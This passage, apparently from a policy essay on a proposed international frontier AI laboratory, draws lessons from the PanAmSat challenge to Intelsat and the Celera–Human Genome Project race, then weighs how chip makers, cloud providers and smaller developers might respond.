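PanAmSat's challenge to Intelsat is a warning for any laboratory that depends on an exclusive right to train frontier models. PanAmSat needed the support of only one powerful member to start undoing a monopoly that more than 100 countries had joined. It had no satellite when it was founded, so a frontier AI company would begin in a much stronger position. However, Intelsat's members lost little except revenue when they let a competitor in. The laboratory's members might defend its monopoly more firmly if they believed that a rival AI project could cause a catastrophe.

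### Celera and the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of laboratory instruments, announced a company that would do the same work in three years for about $300 million. The company, Celera, planned to sell access to its database and to patent some genes.

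Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, responded by roughly doubling its funding for the public project. The project also brought its target date for a complete sequence forward to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. Its scientists kept publishing their data every day, so Celera could use the public data while keeping its own private.

Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project discussed working together in late 1999, but the talks failed because Celera demanded exclusive commercial rights to the combined data. In March 2000, US President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair said that raw genome data should be freely available, and Celera's share price fell sharply. The White House brokered a joint announcement that June. Celera later turned to developing drugs and released its genome data to a public database in 2005.

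The race with Celera sped up the Human Genome Project and kept most of the data free, which is encouraging for a laboratory that would compete with companies instead of banning them. The free data also reduced the value of what Celera was selling, and a laboratory's open models might undercut AI companies in the same way. But the Human Genome Project had an eight-year start and a fixed goal, so Celera had little left to sell once the project had published the genome. An international AI laboratory would start behind, and its competitors could keep releasing better models. Those competitors could also copy whatever the laboratory published, as Celera did with the project's data.

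### Suppliers and smaller developers

Chip makers would be in a similar position to Celera's parent company, which sold sequencing machines to both sides of the genome race and profited whoever won. Nvidia would gain a large customer if governments built a laboratory alongside the companies, and could support it without upsetting its other customers much. It would fight a plan like MAGIC, which would close most of its market for frontier training. Nvidia has also lobbied against restrictions on exports of advanced chips, while Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic both argued for them at Davos.

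Cloud providers could earn money by hosting the laboratory's models or renting it computing power. A provider with no frontier model of its own would have little to lose. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would have to weigh the income against possible losses in the value of their own models and their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. They would probably compete for the laboratory's hosting contracts while lobbying to keep it from selling models.

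The interests of **smaller developers** depend on what the laboratory does with its results. A start-up that builds medical software would welcome a free model or cheap computing time, since it has to buy both from much larger companies. A free public model might be a greater threat than OpenAI to a small company that sells general-purpose models. Leading the Future's donors argue that regulation protects established companies, and some start-ups would probably make the same complaint about a laboratory that gave its largest contracts to Anthropic or Google. Governments could win over many of these start-ups by reserving part of the laboratory's computing power for small companies.
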